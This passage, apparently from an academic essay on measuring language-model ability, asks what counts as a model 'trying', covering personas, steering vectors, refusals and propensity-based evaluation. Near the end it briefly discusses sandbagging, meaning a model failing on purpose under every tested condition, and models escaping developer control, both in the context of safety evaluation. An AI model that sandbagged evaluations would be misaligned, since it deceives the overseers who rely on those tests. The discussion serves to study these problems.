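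Expert characters did better on open-ended questions, where another language model graded the replies. Scores rose by 0.60 points in science and engineering but fell by 0.65 in coding. Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to a more structured layout, which the grader scored higher, not to new knowledge. In two models trained to imitate a reasoning model, every character, whatever its field, raised the scores for reasoning, coding and science. The extra text in the prompt probably mattered more than the expertise. The models Hu and colleagues name are much weaker than today's leading ones, in which these effects may differ in size.

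### Whether it is easier to make a model worse

In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer school mathematics problems as a weak or a strong student. Each model answered 100 problems three times. The table gives the percentage of right answers for six of the seven models.

| Model | No character | Weak student | Strong student |
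|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 94.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 97.7 |
| o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

Lowering performance looks much easier than raising it, but some of these models had almost no room to improve. The smaller Llama model is a fairer test because it could have gained 25 points. It gained 3, while playing the weak student lowered its score by nearly 29. GPT-3.5-turbo had about as much room to improve, and its score hardly changed in either direction.

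Besides character, the two descriptions differed in their instructions about mistakes. The weak student's description included an instruction to make realistic mistakes, which a model can follow without playing a character. The strong student's included an instruction to make no mistakes, which is little help to a model that doesn't know how to avoid them. When Senthil Kumar and colleagues first tried a one-sentence description of each student, the outputs were identical.

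*Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, and its standard prompts did not ask for mistakes. They gave each character an age, a personality and a level of cognitive reflection, the tendency to check one's first intuition. The characters then answered questions that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, many people say that a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long has 27 cubic feet of dirt in it, although a hole contains no dirt.

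Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 471 characters in each of four runs, and every character got full marks on both tests of reflection. Claude Sonnet 5's characters gave the tempting wrong answer on 33.3 percent of the questions in one test, the same rate as people after adjusting for those who had seen the questions before. But about half of Sonnet 5's characters made no mistakes, compared with fewer than a tenth of people.

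In these tests from 2025 and 2026, every large change in accuracy was a drop, and some models' accuracy barely changed. This may be because the ordinary assistant already does about as well as the network can, so an expert character adds nothing.

### Finding a character trait in the network

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to find character traits in a model's activations. Given a trait and a short definition, a program writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the model's average activity under the first set of prompts minus its average activity under the second. In two small open models, steering with the vector for "evil" made the models talk about unethical acts.

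The vector becomes active before the reply begins, so it can predict which character the model is about to play. That would be useful to an evaluator, who needs a sign of trying that doesn't depend on the answer.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped characters in three open models. For each of 275 roles, such as a tutor or a ghost, they collected 1,200 replies and averaged the activations of those in which the model played the role. The main difference between the roles was how much they resembled the model's usual assistant, a pattern that Marks and colleagues cite. Lu and colleagues used this to define a single direction:

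Assistant Axis = average activity as the usual assistant − average activity across the other roles

Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. Qwen 3 32B, told that it was a debugger, gave its name as Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience.

They also tried to hold models in the assistant character by adding just enough activity along the axis to bring it back to a set floor whenever it dropped below. With this change, harmful replies to prompts that assign a dangerous character fell by nearly 60 percent, and overall scores on four ability tests did not drop. Those scores don't rule out an effect of character on ability, because ordinary questions and bounded tasks tend to keep a model in the assistant character anyway.

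### Diligence and carelessness

Several of these maps include traits that resemble diligence. Lu and colleagues found that "conscientious" and "methodical" lie towards the assistant's end of the range of traits, and that "procrastinator" is among the roles least like Llama's assistant. Anthropic also experimented with apathy, which is close to not caring about a task, though a model could sound apathetic and still add numbers correctly.

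Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for features linked to five broad personality traits, including conscientiousness. They compared a model's activity on pairs of sentences that described the same situation but opposite behaviour. They then turned each candidate feature up and down and kept those that steadily changed what the model wrote.

Turning such a feature up or down can affect test scores. In *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), turning down a conscientiousness feature lowered a model's teamwork score from 0.61 to 0.43, while turning it up raised the score only to 0.63. For ethical competence, turning the feature down lowered the score only from 0.46 to 0.44, while turning it up raised the score to 0.62. Both are tests of social skill, and a conscientious character may do well on them by giving the answers a considerate person would give.

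Other studies measure only what a model says about itself. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) moved a small model's conscientiousness score on a questionnaire from about 4.0 to as high as 4.8 and as low as 2.8. The conscientiousness data in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) are yes-or-no questions about attitudes to things like diligence. Answers like these may not show how carefully a model works, since many people would say they value thoroughness and still hand in careless work.

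The closest thing to a direct search for trying is an experiment on persistence, which Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, defined as willingness to retry, vary one's approach and avoid passing the problem to someone else. The probe for persistence was the weakest of five, and steering with it produced no statistically significant change in how the agent worked. The vectors for all five traits, including autonomy and deference, mainly affected whether the agent acted alone or asked the user. This effect doesn't measure diligence, because an agent that asks a sensible question may be trying just as hard as one that doesn't.

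### A character who doesn't try

Adopting a character can't by itself count as trying, since the character may be lazy or uninterested in the task. A network that portrays a bored clerk who writes down the first number that comes to mind has adopted a character as fully as one that portrays a careful accountant.

The definition avoids this by requiring a character who would *try* to do the task, but "try" is the word we wanted to replace. If we don't know what it means for a model to try to add, it doesn't seem to help to say that the model plays someone who tries to add.

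One answer is that characters are easier to understand than networks, since readers can usually tell when a character in a novel is trying. On this view, "try" has its ordinary meaning within the story, and the definition isn't circular. However, a story can describe a character as trying even if nothing in how the network produces the answer corresponds to that trying.

### Portraying effort

A model can write "I'm working really hard on this" before a guess as easily as before a calculation. The clearest examples involve characters who struggle or dislike effort. When o1 played a weak student, its working was hesitant and full of errors, which it often corrected before the end. A second model rated the contrast between o1's reasoning as a weak student and as a strong one, on a scale from 1 (no contrast) to 3 (strong contrast), and the average was 2.7. Yet o1 got 99.0 percent of the problems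 right as the weak student, the same share as with no character.

Weatherhead and colleagues also gave their characters a questionnaire about how much they enjoy hard thinking. The answers closely followed the levels the prompts assigned. Many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's characters therefore said they disliked mental effort, yet they all got full marks on the reflection tests. An evaluator who used these self-descriptions to judge how hard the characters were trying would have learned nothing about their scores.

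### What a character predicts

The best reply is that we needn't look for effort behind the portrayal. A character's aims help predict what a model will do across many prompts, and a thin notion of trying may require nothing more. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Claude's preference against answering harmful requests leads us to expect that it would also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. Similarly, if the Assistant aims to get sums right, we can expect it to correct a mistake that someone points out. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only this kind of explanation.

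This reply also deals with the circularity, since "a character who tries to add" becomes shorthand for a pattern of behaviour.

Some results on reflection support the idea that playing a character can stand in for trying. Weatherhead and colleagues based each character's assigned level on one published test, then gave the characters a newly assembled test for which they had assigned no level. In the three runs where scores varied, the two tests correlated at between 0.88 and 0.97, compared with 0.36 in people. The assigned character therefore predicted performance on new questions, and did so more consistently than a real person's reflection would. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the assigned level did not predict the scores.

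So a character's aims are a useful guide only if the model has taken on the character in the relevant respect. The model's description of itself is poor evidence of that, so an evaluator would have to look at how its answers vary across prompts. But Harding and Sharadin already compare explanations of those answers directly, so it isn't clear what the character adds beyond a convenient summary of the result.

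### The poor student

Suppose a trainee teacher asks a chatbot to play a pupil who works hard but never carries when adding. The trainee asks for 27 + 38, and the chatbot answers, as the pupil, "55, and I checked it twice". The chatbot is doing what a user requested, unlike a base model continuing a page of homework, and 55 is the answer the user wanted.

The pupil is plainly trying to add, so on this account the model is trying to add too. Its answer then counts as a failed attempt and as evidence that it can't add. That conclusion is wrong, because the model would have played the part badly if it had given the correct answer, 65.

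Experiments suggest that errors in such roles often have little to do with ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave the tempting wrong answers until Weatherhead and colleagues told it, for 100 of its less reflective characters, that plausible wrong answers were correct role performance. It then gave them 10.2 percent of the time. With another set of 150 characters, Claude Sonnet 5 gave tempting wrong answers 17.3 percent of the time when it could reason first and 2.3 percent of the time when it could not. If these errors came from an inability to find the right answers, reasoning should have made them rarer, so it may take some work to make the mistakes a particular person would make.

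The reply about prediction doesn't solve the candidate's problem here. We can predict 55, and every other answer the pupil gives, if we know that the pupil wants the right total and never carries. But under the candidate, 55 still counts against the model's ability.

A defender could say that the relevant character is the Assistant, who is playing the pupil. The Assistant is trying to give a convincing performance, so answering 55 succeeds as a performance and isn't an attempt at the right total. This account gives the correct verdict if there is an Assistant behind the pupil. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) objects to describing such cases that way. It discusses a study whose title includes the claim that models can "downplay their cognitive abilities" to fit a character, and proposes saying instead that a model can simulate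 entities with various abilities. On that description, the pupil may be the only character present, with no one deliberately performing below their ability.

An evaluator can sometimes avoid the dispute by asking the model to drop the role and give the correct total. If the model then outputs 65, the pupil's 55 was no evidence that the model can't add, whichever character was trying. If it outputs 55 again, it may be unable to add, or it may still be playing the pupil.

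## What ability claims say under each candidate, and without any

Two evaluators can agree on everything a model printed and still disagree about whether it can add, because they count different replies as attempts.

### One test, several scores

Suppose an evaluator decides that a model can add if at least 80 percent of its attempts succeed, then gives it 100 sums. The model refuses 30. It accepts another 10 but returns only a placeholder, such as "[total]". It answers the other 60 in earnest and gets 54 right. Using probes and patching, the evaluator finds a state that represents addition and drives the output in 65 cases, which are the 60 earnest answers and 5 of the refusals. The model reasoned at length before giving 40 of the earnest answers, and 34 of those 40 were right.

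| What counts as an attempt | Attempts | Right | Success rate | Can it add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply | 100 | 54 | 54% | no |
| Accepting the request | 70 | 54 | 77% | no |
| Output aimed at adding | 60 | 54 | 90% | yes |
| A represented goal | 65 | 54 | 83% | yes |
| Long reasoning | 40 | 34 | 85% | yes |

The rows for the other two candidates are harder to fill in. To apply the fifth candidate, the evaluator needs a separate estimate of what the model would score if it used its capability fully. If that estimate is 95 sums, the model can add, and its goal-directedness is 54 ÷ 95, or about 0.57. But the evaluator then concludes that the model can add from the estimate alone, without using the 100 replies.

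For the sixth candidate, the score depends on how the evaluator assigns replies to characters. If the evaluator assigns all 100 replies to one helpful assistant who would try to add, the score is 54 percent. If the evaluator assigns the 30 refusals to a different character who would not try, the score is 77 percent.

A bigger test would not remove the disagreement, because the gap between 77 and 90 percent comes entirely from whether placeholders count as attempts. Thousands more sums would only narrow the uncertainty in the 90 percent figure, which is based on 60 attempts and has a 95 percent interval of about 80 to 96 percent.

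### Which sums the model avoids

The 90 percent figure shows how often the model succeeds on sums like those it attempted. It made no earnest attempt at the other 40. Had it tried those too, its success rate over the whole test could have been anywhere from 54 percent, with none of them right, to 94 percent, with all of them right, and the results don't narrow this range.

Suppose half the sums were easy and half were hard, and the model mostly avoided the hard ones:

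| | Sums | Attempted | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 48 | 47 | 98% |
| Hard | 50 | 12 | 7 | 58% |

The model still made 60 attempts and got 54 right. But if easy sums and hard sums each count for half, as they did in the test, its success rate is 78 percent and it no longer passes. Even 78 percent may be too high, because the 12 hard sums it attempted may have been the easiest of the hard ones.

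Using long reasoning as the test for trying creates a similar problem. The model gave 20 earnest answers without long reasoning, and all were correct, perhaps because it thinks only briefly about easy sums. Leaving them out lowers the score from 90 to 85 percent, so a model that sensibly saves effort looks worse at adding.

Avoiding queries doesn't always flatter a model. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse exactly the chemistry questions it could answer best.

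An evaluator could give the model the 40 avoided sums again with a prompt that makes it answer them, much as Epifantsev and colleagues got two small models to answer questions the models usually refuse. The new prompt might also change how well the model adds, so the evaluator should also retest some of the first 60 sums with it.

Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020) distinguishes an agent's track record, the share of its actual attempts that succeeded, from its modal success rate, the share of attempts that succeed across all the relevant possible situations. For Jaster, ability depends on the modal success rate, and the track record is only evidence of that rate. The model's 54 out of 60 is a track record, and it is poor evidence if the model chose which sums to attempt.

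### Reliable success

The simplest definition of ability that leaves out trying is reliable success. Harding and Sharadin started from this view before they added their "if" clause. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a model as having a capability if its average performance, over a range of queries and prompts, stays above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. Refusals lower this average, so our model scores 54 percent unless some of the prompts get past its refusals.

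Wang and colleagues use two thresholds for a model's probability of solving a problem. If the probability is practically zero, the problem is out of the model's reach. If it is above a higher threshold, the model can solve the problem reliably, and successes below that threshold may be lucky guesses. But a model that always refuses to do a certain sum also has almost no chance of printing the total, so the sum would count as out of reach even if the model would get it right under another prompt.

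### Succeeding by trying something else

Trying plays a smaller part in the 2017 account by Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan. For a person to be able to do something, the account requires only that they would do it if they tried some practically available action, which can be a different one. Mandelkern gives the example of breathing normally. A person who tries to breathe normally will concentrate on it and breathe oddly, but they can still breathe normally by trying to do something else, such as play the piano for a few minutes.

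This account suits language models in one respect. A base model that responds to a bare addition question with more questions may still print the right total when continuing an answer key. On this account, the model can add if it could try to continue an answer key. But the definition still contains "try", so the account needs one of the candidates to define it.

Which actions count as available also matters. Mandelkern imagines Louise, who can afford one ticket in a lottery with a thousand numbers. If her options are buying a ticket and not buying one, the chance that she can win is one in a thousand. If they include buying each particular ticket, it is certain that she can win, because one of those tickets has the winning number. Similarly, if printing "A", "B", "C" and "D" are all available actions in a multiple-choice test, every model that can print those letters can answer every question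 correctly.

Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that the 2017 account doesn't solve the problem of Lehrer's red sweets. On that account, an action is practically available only if the person could reasonably decide in favour of it, and someone with a severe phobia of red sweets could not reasonably decide to take one. Kittle replies that someone who didn't know they had the phobia could decide to take a sweet and then be unable to try. To exclude this case, the account would have to require that the person is able to try. But Kittle thinks that trying is just acting, described in a way that leaves open whether one succeeds. Being able to try is then the same as being able to act, which is what the account was meant to explain.

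Some of the six candidates avoid this circle. Kittle allows that an account based on choosing could avoid it, because choosing is one particular kind of act and a separate theory could explain the ability to choose. Accepting an instruction is also something particular, so "the model would add if it accepted the request" is not circular. But this conditional leaves open whether a model trained to refuse is able to accept.

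Kittle also criticises the 2017 account for tying general abilities to what happens in normal conditions. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Neither can do it in silence or with both kinds playing. Both have the ability, but it is hard to say what the normal conditions for memorising cards would be. Two models that each need a different prompt raise much the same problem.

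Kittle notes that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction and a warmer atmosphere can hold more moisture, though neither tries to. If "this model can add" is a claim of that kind, it doesn't depend on any candidate for what counts as trying. But the comparison, like the earlier one with elevators, gives us no way to sort a model's failures.

*Abilities and Success* (2019) defines ability without the word "try". On its account, someone can do a thing if an action is available to them and, if they take it, they will do the thing. When it is unsettled whether they will succeed, it is also unsettled whether they can. The model in the temperature example had about an 84 percent chance of printing 57, so before the draw it would be indeterminate whether it could give the right answer on that run. Most claims about models concern what they can do in general, and the 84 percent figure is more useful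 for those.

### Success across situations

Jaster replaces trying with intending, and asks in what share of the relevant situations the intention leads to success. Context determines which situations are relevant and how high a share is enough. Jaster argues that trying is a poor choice because many philosophers regard it as an action. We would then have to explain the ability to try as succeeding when one tries to try, and so on without end.

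Some abilities, such as smelling and digesting, involve no intention. For these, Jaster replaces the intention with a trigger, and the behaviour counts as a success when it is a response to that trigger. A person can smell if they smell something in enough of the relevant situations where there is an odour. We could treat a request for a sum as the trigger for adding. On that view, a model can add if it gives the total in enough of the relevant situations where someone asks for it, whether or not it has intentions.

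Refusals are failures on this version, but they don't always count against a general ability. Jaster considers someone who reads street signs without meaning to. A blindfold doesn't remove this person's general ability, because the relevant situations include ones without it. Similarly, the shop's model keeps its general ability to add, because the relevant situations include ones without the shop's instructions. This reasoning is less helpful when a model refuses because of its training, since the trained network is the same in every situation.

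The trigger version also has trouble with dangerous tasks. If the right response to a request for malware is to refuse, then writing malware might not count as a success, and the request would not be a trigger for it. An evaluator could not then use the account to say that the model is able to write malware. The evaluator could avoid this by judging success against the request alone, regardless of whether anyone should fulfil it.

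A success rate may be too simple for many tasks anyway. Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, says that the most natural measure of how fallible an ability is may be the share of tries that fail, but thinks that philosophers have lacked an adequate account of fallibility. Jaster adds the quality of each performance:

overall success rate = m × reliability + n × achievement

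The weights m and n depend on the context. For sums, n would be close to zero because a total is either right or wrong. For essays, n would be much larger, because a model that reliably produces dull essays is not good at writing them.

### Measuring capability and propensity separately

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, present a mathematical version of the distinction that Voudouris and colleagues draw between capability and propensity. For capability they use a standard formula:

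probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a controls how sharply success falls as difficulty rises. The probability of success always rises with capability, and it is 50 percent when capability equals difficulty.

A propensity can be too strong or too weak, so each question has an ideal band. A model is likely to succeed only if its propensity lies within that band. Suppose a model that prefers red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot has $100 and the blue pot has $101, even a slight preference for red could lead it to choose wrongly. If the blue pot has $200, the band is wider, and only a strong preference would lead it to the wrong choice.

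Readiness to answer is a propensity of this kind. A model with too little declines questions it could answer, and one with too much makes up answers to questions that have none. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, and trained programs to predict which ones each model would get right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions for models with neutral prompts averaged 0.673 when they used only the capabilities each question demanded. Adding the propensities raised this to 0.693. On six existing benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when the program predicted results on a benchmark it had not trained on, and close to zero otherwise.

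These gains are small, but nobody designed the six benchmarks with propensities in mind. The method could matter more for a model that refuses 30 sums out of 100. An evaluator could use a series of prompts that make the model increasingly likely to answer. If its score rises from 54 towards 90, most of the shortfall came from its propensity, and the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether any particular reply was an attempt.

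Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, however, measured propensities with questions easy enough that a lack of capability would not affect the answers. Writing such questions requires knowing roughly what the models can do, so the method has a milder form of the circularity in goal-directedness scores.

### Theories behind a test score

A latent trait, such as θ, is a quantity that explains a pattern of scores but isn't directly observed. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone who treats a test score as evidence of capability relies on a theory of how the two are related, usually without stating it. Most AI evaluators rely on the simplest theory, in which a score is the true score plus random error that averages zero and doesn't depend on ability.

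Refusals don't average out in this way. Jo and Wilson propose adding terms for systematic effects:

observed score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

This puts the shop's instructions in the context term instead of treating them as part of the model's ability. But an evaluator can estimate that term only by varying the context or making assumptions about it.

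Another theory that Jo and Wilson describe lists the skills each question requires. The problem 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. The theory includes a probability that someone with both skills slips and a probability that someone without them guesses right. If our model has mastered addition, 46 of its 100 sums count as slips, though only 6 of those are wrong totals. The slip probability is meant to cover accidents such as lapses of attention, so a model that refuses will seem much more careless than it is.

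Jo and Wilson also suggest measuring a "deliberation propensity" for models that can choose how long to think, meaning how much computation a model tends to use across tasks after adjusting for how much each task requires. An evaluator can then measure effort as a second trait alongside ability and doesn't have to discard the quick answers.

### "Cannot" and "does not"

If nothing a model does counts as trying, we could lose the distinction between a model that cannot add and one that can but does not. Each of the following alternatives recovers part of it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. Jaster separates what the shop's model can do in general from what it can do in the shop. If a model's score rises with its readiness to answer, that is also a reason to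 say that it does not add, rather than that it cannot.

The difference between a latent ability and an absent one depends on where bringing out an ability ends and adding one begins. Researchers disagree about the same boundary in reinforcement learning. These accounts also describe patterns over many replies, which is enough for most claims about ability. When a model refuses to do a particular sum, we can use them to judge whether it usually succeeds at such sums under other conditions, but not whether it refused this one because it was unable to do it.

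### Lucky successes

Requiring reliability rules out ordinary luck. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions has practically no chance of getting 80 right.

Philosophers disagree about whether one lucky success shows an ability. Anthony Kenny could never remember how to spell "seize", so he guessed and was right about half the time. He denied that a correct guess showed he could spell it. Mandelkern thinks a correct guess shows that Kenny was able to spell the word on that occasion, but not that he can spell it in general. Ability claims about models are nearly always general, so evaluators can accept either view.

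Reliable coincidences, such as a perfect score on prompts that state the correct totals, are harder to exclude. Small changes of wording won't expose them, because the model will keep copying the total. An evaluator can expose them by including prompts that contain a wrong total. This check resembles the first part of Harding and Sharadin's test. The alternatives need some such check to exclude these successes, but they don't have to describe it as a test for trying.

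### Fair comparison between models

Suppose a second model attempts all 100 sums and gets 75 right. It beats the first model by 75 to 54 over all the sums, but loses by 75% to 90% over attempts alone. An evaluator who has given up the notion of an attempt can't make the second comparison from these results, but could look for the prompt that suits each model best. If a better prompt stops the refusals and the first model then gets 90 right, it wins, as it did over attempts alone. Giving both models the same prompt wouldn't by itself make the comparison fair, just as testing both Mary and Marty in silence wouldn't.

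Evaluators often don't report these conditions. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined the literature on language model evaluation and found that only 21 percent of the full-text articles on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on. They estimate that about half of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of specific models. In their view, a capability claim that leaves out how testers elicited the capability is a claim about a test configuration.

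In one illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, a test falls a little short in nine respects, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning setting. If each shortfall leaves 95 percent of what the model can do and the effects multiply, the test shows only 63 percent of it (0.95⁹). They acknowledge that real conditions interact, so this is only a rough guide.

Knowing that a model tried would not correct for most of these shortfalls. A model without a web browser can try in earnest to answer a question about today's news and fail. Fair comparison therefore depends at least as much on what Carro and colleagues call "operational context" as on a candidate for trying. That context includes the model's tools, temperature and token budget.

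### The claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability

A notion of trying matters more when an evaluator reports that a model can't do something dangerous. Suppose a model succeeds at none of 300 malware tasks. If all 300 replies were attempts, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the model succeeds in fewer than 1 percent of attempts. If 290 were refusals, leaving only 10 attempts, the success rate per attempt could be as high as 26 percent at the same confidence level.

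Without a notion of trying, the evaluator has to make a different claim, such as that the model's success rate stays at or below some threshold under all conditions within a stated range. The 2017 account gives "can't" a similar meaning, since a person is unable to do something only if no available action would bring it about. For a model that criminals might misuse, the relevant actions are theirs, such as writing prompts, retraining the network or sampling thousands of replies. Here it is natural to say the user does the trying, though that reading did not help to distinguish the three ways of failing to add.

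This recovers the safety claim but makes it harder to support. If an evaluator knew that the model was trying, a failure under good conditions would be strong evidence of inability. Without that knowledge, each failed prompt rules out little beyond itself and similar prompts.

Other safety claims concern what a model could do for its own ends, such as escaping its developer's control. Looking for the best conditions is less reliable here because a sandbagging model might fail under every condition tested. Measuring propensities helps only if the evaluator can change them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that most models followed prompts designed to shift their propensities, but a few hardly responded for some propensities. If a model did not respond to prompts meant to make it attempt a dangerous task, either its capability or its propensity could still explain its low score.

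### Alignment as trying

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He meant this to describe the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In his example, an AI buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts this AI as aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted.

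In a claim about ability, trying is only a condition, whereas Christiano's definition is entirely about what the AI is trying to do. Replacing "trying" with reliable success would change the definition's meaning, since the AI that buys apples fails and would no longer count as aligned. Acceptance and effort would also fail as replacements, because a misaligned AI could accept every instruction and work hard at something else.

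The idea of output aimed at a task works better, provided the task is to do whatever the operator wants. If the AI learns that the operator prefers oranges, it should start buying oranges. Højmark and colleagues ran this kind of test by changing what models believed about users' and graders' preferences. One could report their results as a propensity to follow one party's wishes over another's, without mentioning trying. This recovers the testable part of Christiano's definition.

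It is less clear that a propensity measured in one setting will carry over to others. We expect a person who is trying to help to keep trying when circumstances change, and to look for another way if the first one fails. A model that follows its users' preferences about Python may not do the same when running a company's accounts. The definition also needs a subject, and it again matters whether that subject is the network or the character. An assistant character could be trying to do what the operator wants while the same network can still portray a character who isn't.

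### Different stand-ins for different purposes

A pluralist would say we don't have to choose one stand-in for trying. A school looking for a tutor should care about the 54 percent, because a refused sum doesn't help a pupil. Someone studying how well networks add should care more about the 90 percent, corrected for which sums the model avoided. If the task were dangerous, a cautious evaluator might start from 94 percent, the most the model could have scored if it had attempted every sum.

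Ordinary claims about ability vary in this way too. In an example of Kittle's, Ann wants to take her elderly father out for coffee and asks her brother whether their father is able to walk to the car. Her brother understands that she means a short, flat driveway, not hills or a forty-minute walk. Kittle concludes that the speaker's intentions help determine which conditions matter. Jo and Wilson likewise think no theory of capability is strictly better than the others, and offer a card where evaluators can record their assumptions.

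Pluralism works only if people say which stand-in for trying they are using. Otherwise, a developer could tell customers that its model succeeds 90 percent of the time and tell a regulator worried about the same skill that the figure is 54 percent, and both statements would be true. A regulator who sets a threshold therefore has to decide in advance which replies count as tries.

An instrumentalist would add that a stand-in needn't correspond to anything in the model as long as it leads to good decisions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* treats capability in roughly this way, as a stable pattern of performance that helps developers decide what training data a model needs. After the test of 100 sums, a developer would probably use different data to fix the 30 refusals than to fix the 6 wrong totals, and the placeholders might need something else. Sorting the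 replies is useful even if "attempt" is only a label for one of the groups.

On this view, evaluators can compare stand-ins by how well they predict what models do, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did when they added propensities to their predictions. This works when someone can observe the result, but less well for dangerous abilities, where the important predictions may be about conditions nobody has tested. Two stand-ins could predict a model's replies equally well on every prompt an evaluator uses and still give different predictions about what the network would do after someone trained its refusals away.
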